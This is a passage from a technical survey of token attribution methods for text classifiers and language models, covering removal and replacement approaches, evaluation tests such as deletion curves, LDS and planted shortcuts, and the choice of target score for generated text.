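All these methods assume that the model's output on an altered text shows what the missing words contributed, but deleting words usually leaves text that nobody would write. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment model that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." as positive, but deleting "masterpiece" leaves "It's a .", which it labels negative. Many words in a positive review would therefore look important even if they carried no sentiment, while deletions from a negative review might not change the output.

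Researchers often say that texts with words removed are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that if a trained model's confidence drops when words are removed, the removal caused the drop. They object that the model was never trained to respond to such texts, so its response depends partly on accidents such as the random values its weights started from. The scores therefore only partly reflect what the model learned, which is what people expect an explanation to show.

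One remedy is to train the model on extra copies of its examples with at least half the tokens removed. On six classification datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and made the models much more robust to missing words. It suits a developer building a small classifier, but not someone who wants to explain an existing large model, because retraining produces a different model.

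Replacing a token with a mask symbol keeps the sentence's length and word order. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) turns "He is a green hand" into "He is a [MASK] hand", and argues that this removes the word's meaning without creating unnatural input. That seems too optimistic, because most models that write text never see a mask during training. Some models do learn to fill in masks during their early training, but a classifier built from one may never see a mask while it learns its task. Another option is to block attention to a token, so that no other position can take in information from it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) tests scores this way because blocking attention leaves the tokens and their positions unchanged. Unlike the other forms of removal, it requires control over the model's internals.

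A third approach replaces the word with others that fit the context. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average the model's output over these replacements:

f(x₋ᵢ) ≈ Σₜ p(t | the other words) × f(x with t in position i).

The method weights each replacement word by its probability under BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks. In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but "not" is unlikely there and so has little weight in the average. Over 500 explanations, words that people had marked as neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with the padding symbol.

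Deletion measures whether a model's verdict depends on a word being there, while replacement measures how much it matters that the writer chose that word and not another. Harbecke and Alt use a similar replacement method on the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a model correctly calls negative. Deleting "forced" hardly changes the result, because the rest of the phrase is negative enough. But many of the possible replacements, such as "warm", "beautiful" and "sweet", turn the verdict positive, so replacement gives "forced" a high score. Across film reviews, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.52.

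### Removal in models that write

A language model can be treated as a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary. In an example from *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a model is given "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and assigns "No" a probability of about 36% as the next token. Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP can then use the log-probability of "No" as the target score. These methods don't need access to the model's weights, but they do need its probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. The same article reports that GPT-5 and Claude returned no probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini returned them only for the most likely tokens.

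*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) is a replacement method designed for this setting. It starts with random scores, then repeatedly replaces a random 30% of the tokens with words suggested by RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and measures how far the probability of the original next token falls. Each time, it raises the scores of the replaced tokens according to the size of the fall and lowers the others by the same amount. It stops when it can replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores and still find the original next token among the model's three most likely. A final softmax makes all the scores positive, so ReAGent can't show that a word counted against the output.

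On six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, ReAGent beat seven other methods in more than half of the comparisons, and was the only one that consistently did better than random scores. The case for plausible replacements is weaker than these results suggest, because when Zhao and Shan used random tokens from the vocabulary instead, one of their two measures of faithfulness rose on all six models. Random tokens were slower, taking 3,000 to 5,000 rounds on average compared with 100 to 400 for RoBERTa's words. The faithfulness tests blank out parts of the embeddings, which makes the input unnatural, as random tokens do, so the tests may favour methods that disturb the text in a similar way.

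*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* does without a second model and takes the replacements from the model it explains. If y is the answer to a prompt x, then

score of token i = log { p(y | x) / Σₜ p(t | the rest of x) × p(y | x with t in position i) }.

A language model predicts each token only from the earlier ones, but the gap has words on both sides, so the method uses Bayes' rule. For each candidate t, it multiplies the probability of t after the earlier words by the probability of the later words given t, then divides by the sum of these products for all candidates. This needs probabilities for the prompt as well as the answer, so in practice the user has to run the model locally. It is also very slow. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt would need 4 million altered copies, though the researchers suggest trying only the more likely candidates, as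 Kim and colleagues did.

In tests on seven prompts and six small models, the new scores were the best or close to it in most comparisons with five other methods, including LIME, leave-one-out and ReAGent. Seven prompts are too few for firm conclusions, but one shows how the scores can help explain a bad answer. A question about the Cassini space probe began with the label "Passage", which a small Llama model splits into the tokens "Pass" and "age". The model's answer was garbled, and "age" had a negative score, which means that other tokens would have made that answer more likely. The model's probabilities favoured "entence" in place of "age". Changing the label to "Sentence" made the answer coherent, and the non-word "Passentence" worked just as well.

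Tokens that were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt mostly scored close to zero, because the likely replacements for a predictable token include the token itself. A low score may therefore mean that a token was redundant, even if the model used it.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores tokens using only text. It sends the model shortened prompts and compares each response with the response to the full prompt. The target score is the similarity of the two responses' word counts, with rarer words counting for more. The method tries every prompt with just one token removed, plus a random sample of other shortened prompts. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent.

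TokenSHAP gives all the sampled subsets equal weight, while the Shapley formula weights them by size, so its scores can differ from true Shapley values even if it tries every subset. With no random sample, it ranks tokens exactly as leave-one-out does. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that extra subsets clearly improved accuracy only when they sampled about 40% or more of all subsets. If a 20-token prompt needed the same share, it would take more than 400,000 runs.

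The published evidence for TokenSHAP is also thin. The researchers inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for scores assigned at random, which should show no gap. Comparing responses by word counts is also crude, since "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" count as nearly the same.

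Methods that use only text also face a problem because models usually pick their words partly at random. The Shapley formula adds the score of a subset in one place and subtracts it in another. If the model answers the same shortened prompt differently each time, the two don't cancel, and the scores no longer add up to the correct total. Naudot and colleagues solve this by storing the first response to each subset and reusing it. They tested this by asking GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease from a list of 4 to 10 symptoms, with each symptom as one unit. Compared with the full calculation, the stored version gave the most stable results and leave-one-out the least. But storing responses hides the randomness, so the model may look more predictable than it is.

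## How are attribution scores tested?

Different methods can give the same word very different scores. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to a BERT classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. The length of the gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, gradient-times-input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer could not tell from these scores whether the model was reacting to famous names.

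Since nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to check the scores against, most tests rely on removing text.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest attribution score, and runs the model after each removal. If the ranking is good, the target score falls early. An insertion test starts with an empty text and adds tokens in the same order, so a good ranking should make the target score rise early. Plotting the target score against the number of tokens removed or added gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the test in a single number.

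Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over the same kind of curves. For a text x of L words, Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write them as

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σₗ [f(x) − f(only the top l words of x)],

where l runs from 0 to L. High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the top words should hurt. Low sufficiency is good, because the top words alone should nearly restore the output. Versions that Hase and colleagues use remove or keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

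In the earlier example "not interesting", the score for the target "negative" is 1.5 for both words together, 0.5 for "not" alone, −2 for "interesting" alone and 0 for neither. If an explanation ranks "not" first, comprehensiveness is (0 + 3.5 + 1.5)/3, or about 1.67, and sufficiency is (1.5 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.83. The opposite ranking swaps the two numbers. The ranking that starts with "not" therefore scores better on both measures, as it should.

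*Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy examples that the range of possible scores depends on the model. If any one of ten positive words is enough for a positive prediction, the model stays confident until all ten are removed, and even a perfect ranking gets a low comprehensiveness score. Comparing that score with another model's is therefore misleading. The paper proposes normalising each score by the lowest and highest scores possible for that model, which takes a lot of computation.

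### Two tests for generated text

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, define two tests for models that answer a question from a supplied text. Both work with any unit, from words to whole documents. Let R be the response, C the supplied text and Q the question. The first test is the top-k log-probability drop:

top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without its k highest-scoring units, Q).

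A drop of 2.3 means the response has become about ten times less likely. The test always uses the original response because, as Nguyen points out, generating a new one would measure something different.

The second test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It removes random sets of units and asks whether the scores predict the results. Let v₁ to vₘ be lists of switches that say which units each altered text keeps, let f(vⱼ) be the probability of the original response given that text, and let s·vⱼ be the sum of the scores of the units it keeps. Then

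LDS = ρ({f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)}, {s·v₁, …, s·vₘ}),

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. It equals 1 if the summed scores put all the altered texts in the right order. The top-k drop checks only which units come first, while LDS also depends on the scores further down.

### Why removal tests favour removal methods

Leave-one-out scores each unit by the drop that removing it causes, so no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. Zhou and Shah prove that the same is true of two other tests. One checks whether removing the top word flips the predicted label, and the other correlates the scores with the effects of removing each word separately. LDS is similarly close to what ContextCite, proposed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is fitted to do. ContextCite fits a linear surrogate to the effects of random removals, and LDS measures how well a linear formula predicts the effects of further random removals.

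Zhou and Shah ask why anyone should use a general method if one of these measures captures quality. They searched directly for the word ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences, their search reached a difference of 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP, 0.481 for Integrated Gradients and 0.006 for random scores. Its explanations also did well on other tests and showed no strong sign of exploiting quirks of the model. Hase and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which every method had the same computing budget, and only their own search consistently beat trying explanations at random.

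These results are useful evidence of what deletion would do, but weaker evidence of what the model relied on in the intact text. If the model reacts oddly to gaps and a removal method counts that reaction as importance, a removal test will repeat the error. A test called ROAR tries to avoid this by removing the top-scoring inputs throughout a dataset, retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. It evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it can't check a single one.

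Removal tests also can't separate irrelevant text from text that repeats what the model learned in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage which correctly says that a command works in an old version of pandas, a Python library. If the model learned this in training, removing the passage may not change the answer. A removal method then gives the passage a low score, and that score passes a removal test. The score is wrong if it is meant to show whether the passage supports the answer, but right if it is meant to show whether the passage changed the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls removal tests unsuitable for large language models, since a model may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. That seems too strong, because it is useful to learn that the input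 made no difference.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a different distortion in two measures that Zhao and Shan had used to test ReAGent. These measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, blank out embeddings at random. For Soft-NS, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying. For Soft-NC, it has an 80% chance of going. If Δ is the resulting shift in the model's next-token probabilities, and Δ₀ is the shift when every embedding is blank, then

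Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ)/Δ₀ and Soft-NC = Δ/Δ₀.

A method with generally high scores keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, which can improve its results whether or not it has found the right words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients and two other gradient methods kept about 18 to 21. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, much better than the 0.089 for Integrated Gradients.

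The fix is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. If four words score 0.81, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.16, the test keeps 1.82 of them on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the test keeps 2.6. The ranking of the words stays the same. The new measures, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, compare methods at the same π. Huang and Chan repeated this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculated the area under each resulting curve.

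They also introduced a gradient method, Grad-ELLM. In each layer, it gives token i the score

Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic),

where v_ic is the c-th number in the token's value vector, w_c is the slope of the next token's logit with respect to the c-th number in the attention output, and λᵢ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores from several layers. Because negative results become zero, the method can't show evidence against an output.

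No method was clearly best on π-Soft-NS. With Llama, four gradient methods averaged between 0.500 and 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. Only gradient-times-input was in the top three for both Llama and Mistral. ReAGent beat only random scores on both models, although Huang and Chan ran it with at most 32 search steps, far fewer than it normally takes.

Grad-ELLM had the best average score on π-Soft-NC, with 0.919 on Llama against 0.887 for the runner-up, and 0.520 on Mistral against 0.517. The Llama result depends on one of the five datasets, a set of yes-or-no questions where scores are several times larger than on the other four. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would come fourth on Llama. For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers to combine that worked best on these same measures, which gives their method an advantage.

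More worryingly, all the methods mostly beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text (π above 0.5). Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need the surrounding words or the methods rank the wrong words highest. Either way, their results give little support to explanations that highlight only a few words.

### Does completeness make scores useful?

One could also test whether the scores add up to the correct total, but Sarpong and Commey note that complete methods pass this test trivially. Nguyen found that Integrated Gradients, which is supposed to be complete, failed the test on OLMoE but still gave useful rankings. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, and its output can jump when it sends a token through different subnetworks. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the correct total was 47% of that total. Holding the choice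 of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

Even so, the rankings beat random ones on 91% of the target tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with the advantage over random rankings (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). A random order is a weak baseline, but the result suggests that having scores that don't add up is a poor reason to discard a ranking.

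Completeness can also be a drawback. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

Imagine a user who wants to know whether slightly raising an input would raise or lower the output, and who has only the scores to go by. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right when the first answer is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. The theorem says that

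specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, so the scores can't guarantee anything better than guessing.

A case with one input shows why. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the actual input be x = 1. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another model's output rises from 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Completeness forces both scores to equal f(1) − f(0) = 1, yet a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second. The score depends on the model's output at the distant baseline, but the question is how the output changes near the actual input.

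The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around its current value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range that the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of inputs, so scoring whole sentences would not avoid it.

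This is a worst-case result, and training might produce only models for which the scores do help. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility on five tabular and three image datasets, but none containing text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

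Some methods still work despite the theorem. If the model is linear, the scores reveal its behaviour. Plain gradients correctly measure the effect of very small changes. And a user can always run the model on many altered inputs, though this can be slow. One example with ten inputs needs about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive to them, with no false alarms.

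The proof covers continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would also work for inputs with more than a few possible values. It does not directly cover a word that is either present or absent, but complete scores can still mislead in that case. For example, when the target is "positive", the Shapley value of "interesting" in "not interesting" is +0.5, but removing the word raises the target score by 1.

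### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues created cases where the right answer is known. They made up tokens that appear nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of some training examples, and set the labels of those copies by a rule. The model could then learn the rule as a shortcut. They used three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
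- **Ordered pair:** #0 followed by #1 means label 0, and the reverse order means label 1.

For the last two rules, they also put only one of the special tokens into ordinary examples, so that one token would not be enough to predict the label.

They then checked that the model had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, the trained models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models that had never seen the shortcut scored 50%. A good method should therefore rank the shortcut tokens first. Precision is the share of them that it places in the top k, where k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other rules. These are the results for long film reviews, where LSTM is an older, recurrent type of network:

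| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME (3,000 samples) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients (mask baseline) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gradient-times-input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient-times-input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

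Methods that did well on single tokens often did not do well on pairs. A precision of 0.5 on a pair typically means that the method finds one token and misses the other. A second measure, the mean rank, is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find both. On a dataset of toxic comments, two ways of summarising the LSTM's gradients had similar precision on ordered pairs, 0.56 and 0.60, but their mean ranks were 13 and 21.

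Gradient length was clearly the best method for BERT here, but came last of the five standard methods in Zhou and Shah's removal test, with a score of 0.218. That test used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and film-review sentences like some of those in the shortcut tests. One likely reason for the poor result is that gradient length has no sign, so it can rank words that count against the verdict near the top, and deleting those words makes the model more confident. This does no harm when the task is to find a planted token that decides the verdict. Shortcut tests suit a developer looking for that kind of bug, but they are less informative about ordinary reviews, where many words count for or against the verdict.

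Even tests of faithfulness rank methods differently. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews. Gradients came first on two of its four measures of faithfulness, LIME on one, and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, on one. SHAP best matched the words that people had marked, which is a measure of plausibility.

### Randomization and human prediction

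A randomization test replaces a model's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. If the same words stay highlighted, the scores can't reflect what the model learned. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes a related check that uses data in which no word or position carries information about the label. A method that still favours certain words or positions is itself biased. Passing such tests is a minimum requirement, since scores can respond to training and still be wrong.

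Another approach is to test whether people predict the model's output better with the explanation than without it. But an explanation can help simply by giving the answer away. People who see only "warm" highlighted in "a warm film with a slow middle" can guess that the verdict was positive, even if the model ignored that word. In a stricter version, people predict what the model would do with a changed text, for example if "warm" became "long", so they have to use the explanation to work out how the model behaves.

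### Which tests could detect a failure above the token?

Removal tests can work with larger units than tokens. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports a deletion test that blanks out whole sentences of the prompt, starting with the highest-scoring, which can reveal that a method has ranked them badly. The usual test deletes the top tokens wherever they occur, so it removes a whole phrase at once only if all its tokens happen to rank together. This matters in an example from Huang and Chan, a negative review in which Grad-ELLM put all of "very little positive" among its top tokens, while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or words near it.

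A deletion test also can't tell whether an explanation represents an interaction, because it uses only the order of the scores, but LDS can. For "not interesting", with "positive" as the target, the correct order from lowest to highest is both words, "not" alone, neither word, "interesting" alone. Shapley values predict this order with the first two swapped, which gives an LDS of 0.8 over the four texts. No pair of scores could reach 1, because "interesting" would need a positive score to rank above the empty text and a negative one to rank "not interesting" below "not". A low LDS can therefore reveal that words act jointly, if the random removals separate them often enough. But LDS can also be low because the scores are bad, so it doesn't identify the cause.

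Attribution scores for passages are often hard to test because several passages contain the same information. Trinh and colleagues therefore use answer accuracy to measure both how much of the full context's benefit the top passages provide alone and how much of it disappears without them. With Llama 3 8B, the top passage chosen by TokenShapley provided 46% of the benefit alone, but removing it eliminated only 6% of it. Either measure by itself would give a misleading picture of the passage's importance.

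Planted pairs can expose a method that finds only half of a phrase. In the ordered pair, the order of the tokens decides the label, but even a perfect result only highlights both tokens and looks the same whichever comes first. Bastings and colleagues accept that such scores do not reveal interactions or the model's logic, and they doubt that a reader could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. In principle, researchers could plant a shortcut in the tone or argument of a whole document, but they would have to make sure that no single word gave it away, and then find an explanation that could express it.

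Asking people to predict the model's output from an explanation is the most flexible test, because it works with any form of explanation and any change to the text. For example, people could read an explanation of the model's response to a complaint letter, then predict its response to a politer version. This tests whether the explanation helps them predict the effect of tone, which deleting individual words can't isolate. However, the test needs many participants, and a poor result may mean that the explanation was accurate but hard to understand.

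## What is being explained when the output is a whole text?

A classifier that labels a review as positive produces one output to explain. A model that writes a 200-word answer makes a few hundred predictions, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* describes how methods designed for classifiers can explain each of these predictions separately. Explaining a sentence or a whole answer also requires deciding how to combine many predictions into one target score, and whether the model's own words can receive attribution scores as well as the prompt.

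### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone states which question they answer. Nguyen calls this statement an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE: the score, the conditioning, the output, the process and the eligible features. Here are three possible contracts for the earlier translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir":

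| Element | Next word, whole input | Next word, prompt only | Whole answer, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (the number to explain) | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of all four words |
| Conditioning (what stays fixed) | nothing | "Le chien est" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Output (the text to explain) | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process (how the model writes) | left to right | left to right | left to right |
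| Eligible features (what can get a score) | prompt and "Le chien est" | prompt | prompt |

The model still reads text that stays fixed, but the method neither alters that text nor scores it.

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to this translation under each contract. The scores concentrated on "Le chien est" under the first contract, because those words help to predict what comes next, and on "black" under the second. Both results are correct, but only the second shows which English word accounts for "noir".

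The third contract adds up the log-probabilities of all four French words, which can hide detail. If "dog" adds 3 to the log-probability of "chien" and "black" adds 3 to that of "noir", both score 3 for the whole answer, and these scores don't show which French word each one made more likely. A prompt word that adds 2 to one part of an answer and subtracts 2 from another scores 0, although it affected both.

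The generation process matters most for diffusion models, which refine their output in steps. If such a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", one can ask which step fixed that answer. A method has to disturb the steps to find out, because removing words from the prompt would test the influence of those words instead.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a model summarises a report and includes a false statement. A developer runs an attribution method on the false word and finds that most of the score falls on the preceding words of the summary and little falls on the report. The developer would commit what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy by concluding that the report had nothing to do with the error. The fallacy is to treat scores for the model's own words as if they measured the prompt's influence.

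Suppose a model's summary of a report contains a false word, and a developer scores each earlier word, in both the report and the summary, by how much it helped to predict the false one. These scores can be correct without showing which part of the report contributed to the error. To find that out, the developer can keep the earlier words of the summary fixed and score only the report. The choice affects what the developer tries to fix, because the first set of scores points to how the model continues its own text, and the second to a passage in the report. Even the second set leaves out any influence the report had on the earlier words of the summary. This omission matters more when a model writes out long reasoning before its answer.

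Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE's answers to 120 questions from a public dataset. When every token could receive a score, the model's own words received 29% of the total score (ignoring signs), the question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to the markers that format a chat, much of it to the first token in the text, which carries no content.

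Excluding the model's own words from the explanation also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and their top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average. One reason is that the two calculations use different baselines. The first blanks out both the prompt and the partial answer, while the second blanks out only the prompt, so the gradients along the paths from baseline to input differ.

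These figures come from answers of at most 16 tokens and from a single attribution method. In longer answers, the model's own words would probably take a larger share because there are more of them. Integrated Gradients also has large errors on OLMoE, where its attributions don't add up to the correct total, so part of the disagreement between the two rankings may be due to error in the method.

### Which number to explain

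Even for a single token, the choice of target score affects the explanation. Nguyen compared the rankings of prompt tokens when the target was scored by logit, log-probability or probability. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

The logit of "noir" depends only on "noir", while its log-probability also depends on the competition:

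log p(noir) = z(noir) − log Σₜ exp z(t),

where z is the logit and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A prompt word that raises every logit by the same amount therefore counts towards the logit but not towards the log-probability.

The low correlation between probability and log-probability is more surprising, since one always rises with the other. The slope of the probability equals the slope of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. At a single point this multiplier is the same for every token, so gradient-times-input would rank the tokens identically for both targets. Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path on which the probability changes, so the parts of the path are weighted differently for the two targets. The figure of 0.47 therefore may not hold for other methods.

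An explanation can target a property of the whole next-token distribution instead of a particular token. Liu and colleagues measure the influence of token t as the length of vᵀJₜ, where Jₜ contains the derivatives of the network's final vector with respect to the token's embedding. The vector v selects what to explain, which can be the logit of a particular token, the direction that most changes the whole distribution, or the model's confidence, meaning how sharply the distribution peaks.

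The second choice suits text that could continue in several good ways. When a small Llama model translated Dante, it gave "world" a high probability as the translation of "mondo". For "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" (roughly, "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind"), it spread the probability over words that would begin different phrasings. Explaining any one of those words would mean explaining an arbitrary choice. The two targets that don't specify a token were the ones that did well in the removal tests mentioned earlier, even though those tests measured the probability of one particular token. Liu and colleagues infer that words that move the whole distribution usually affect its likely predictions too.

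### Why this word and not that one?

Choosing a word involves several decisions at once, about grammar, topic and tone. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores mostly highlight "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking".

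Their solution is to explain the difference between two candidates, using the target score

z(barking) − z(crying).

The scores show that "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying", and that "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking", since people are more likely to want to stop a dog from barking than from walking. A contrast also gives the same result with logits as with log-probabilities, because the two differ by a term that is the same for every candidate and cancels in the subtraction.

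Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where an earlier word determines which ending is grammatical. With GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always beat random ones. The advantage tended to be larger when the word was further from the ending. This test assumes that the models follow the rules of grammar, so it is partly a test of plausibility.

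Ten graduate students in machine learning also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient-times-input and 65.6% with its contrastive version, so contrast helped only slightly. When GPT-2 had assigned the higher probability to the wrong word, students using the contrastive version were right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

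*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that contrastive gradients still approximate the model by a straight line, so they have the same errors as ordinary gradients. A more basic problem is that many real errors have no obvious alternative word. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would correct the answer, with a logit gap of more than 1 between the two. They found such pairs for 17% of failures on long agent tasks, about 20% on coding and on following instructions, and 41% on mathematics.

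The scores could be informative where a pair existed. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma in this model, but it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. The researchers judged from the scores that most of the usable failures outside mathematics had a visible cause of this kind.

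A score for each word of the prompt can hardly explain a mistake in arithmetic. Qwen3-0.6B, for example, wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.40, when the digit after 1.4 should have been 1. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting whole phrases or steps of reasoning, because some failures build up gradually and have no single wrong token. *CELL your Model* (2024) describes a method that already works with whole responses, making small edits to the prompt until the response changes in a quality the user has chosen, such as fairness.

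### Scoring a whole answer

When a text has more than one token, the quantity explained is usually F, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The text can be a single word, a sentence or everything the model wrote. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum for whole outputs, with gradient, removal and sampling methods.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, designed a method specifically for this target. It runs the model twice on the same stored answer, once with the original prompt and once with a token that marks the end of a text in place of every prompt token to be explained. The scores divide the difference in F between the two runs. To calculate them, the method works backwards through the network as a gradient calculation would, but it replaces each slope with

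(h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀),

where a is the input to a step, h is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the original and masked runs. When two changing quantities multiply each other, as attention weights and values do, it splits their joint effect equally. The scores then add up to the full difference, and their signs show which words supported the answer and which opposed it.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods, including AttnLRP, on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. In a deletion test that measured the probability of the entire reasoning and answer, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the tasks. The gap was widest on a set of mathematics problems, where it scored 0.232 and the next best method scored 0.349 (lower is better).

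Liang and colleagues say that because the scores add up, users can sum them to explain sentences and passages. A sentence's sum is its share of the effect of removing all the scored text together. This share can differ from the effect of removing that sentence alone. In the earlier example of x₁·x₂, an equal split gives each input 1/2, but removing either one reduces the output by the full 1.

### Wording and meaning

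Log-probability measures how likely a model is to produce exact words, but the same meaning can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when either would be a correct answer. Suppose a model gives "computer" a probability of 0.6 and "PC" 0.3, and removing one word from the prompt swaps the two numbers. The log-probability of "computer" falls by 0.69, so the removed word looks important, but the probability of an answer with the same meaning is still 0.9.

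The total log-probability of a long answer also gives no extra weight to the words that matter most to its meaning. Raising the log-probability of "not" by 1 changes the total as much as raising that of "moreover" by 1.

Alternatively, the model can write a new answer to each altered prompt, and the target score measures how close in meaning that answer is to the original answer. A separate model turns each answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Naudot and colleagues used this target in their tests with GPT-4.1 mini. It requires no access to probabilities, and a paraphrase lowers the score only slightly. But like any test that generates new answers, it doesn't show what made the original words likely.

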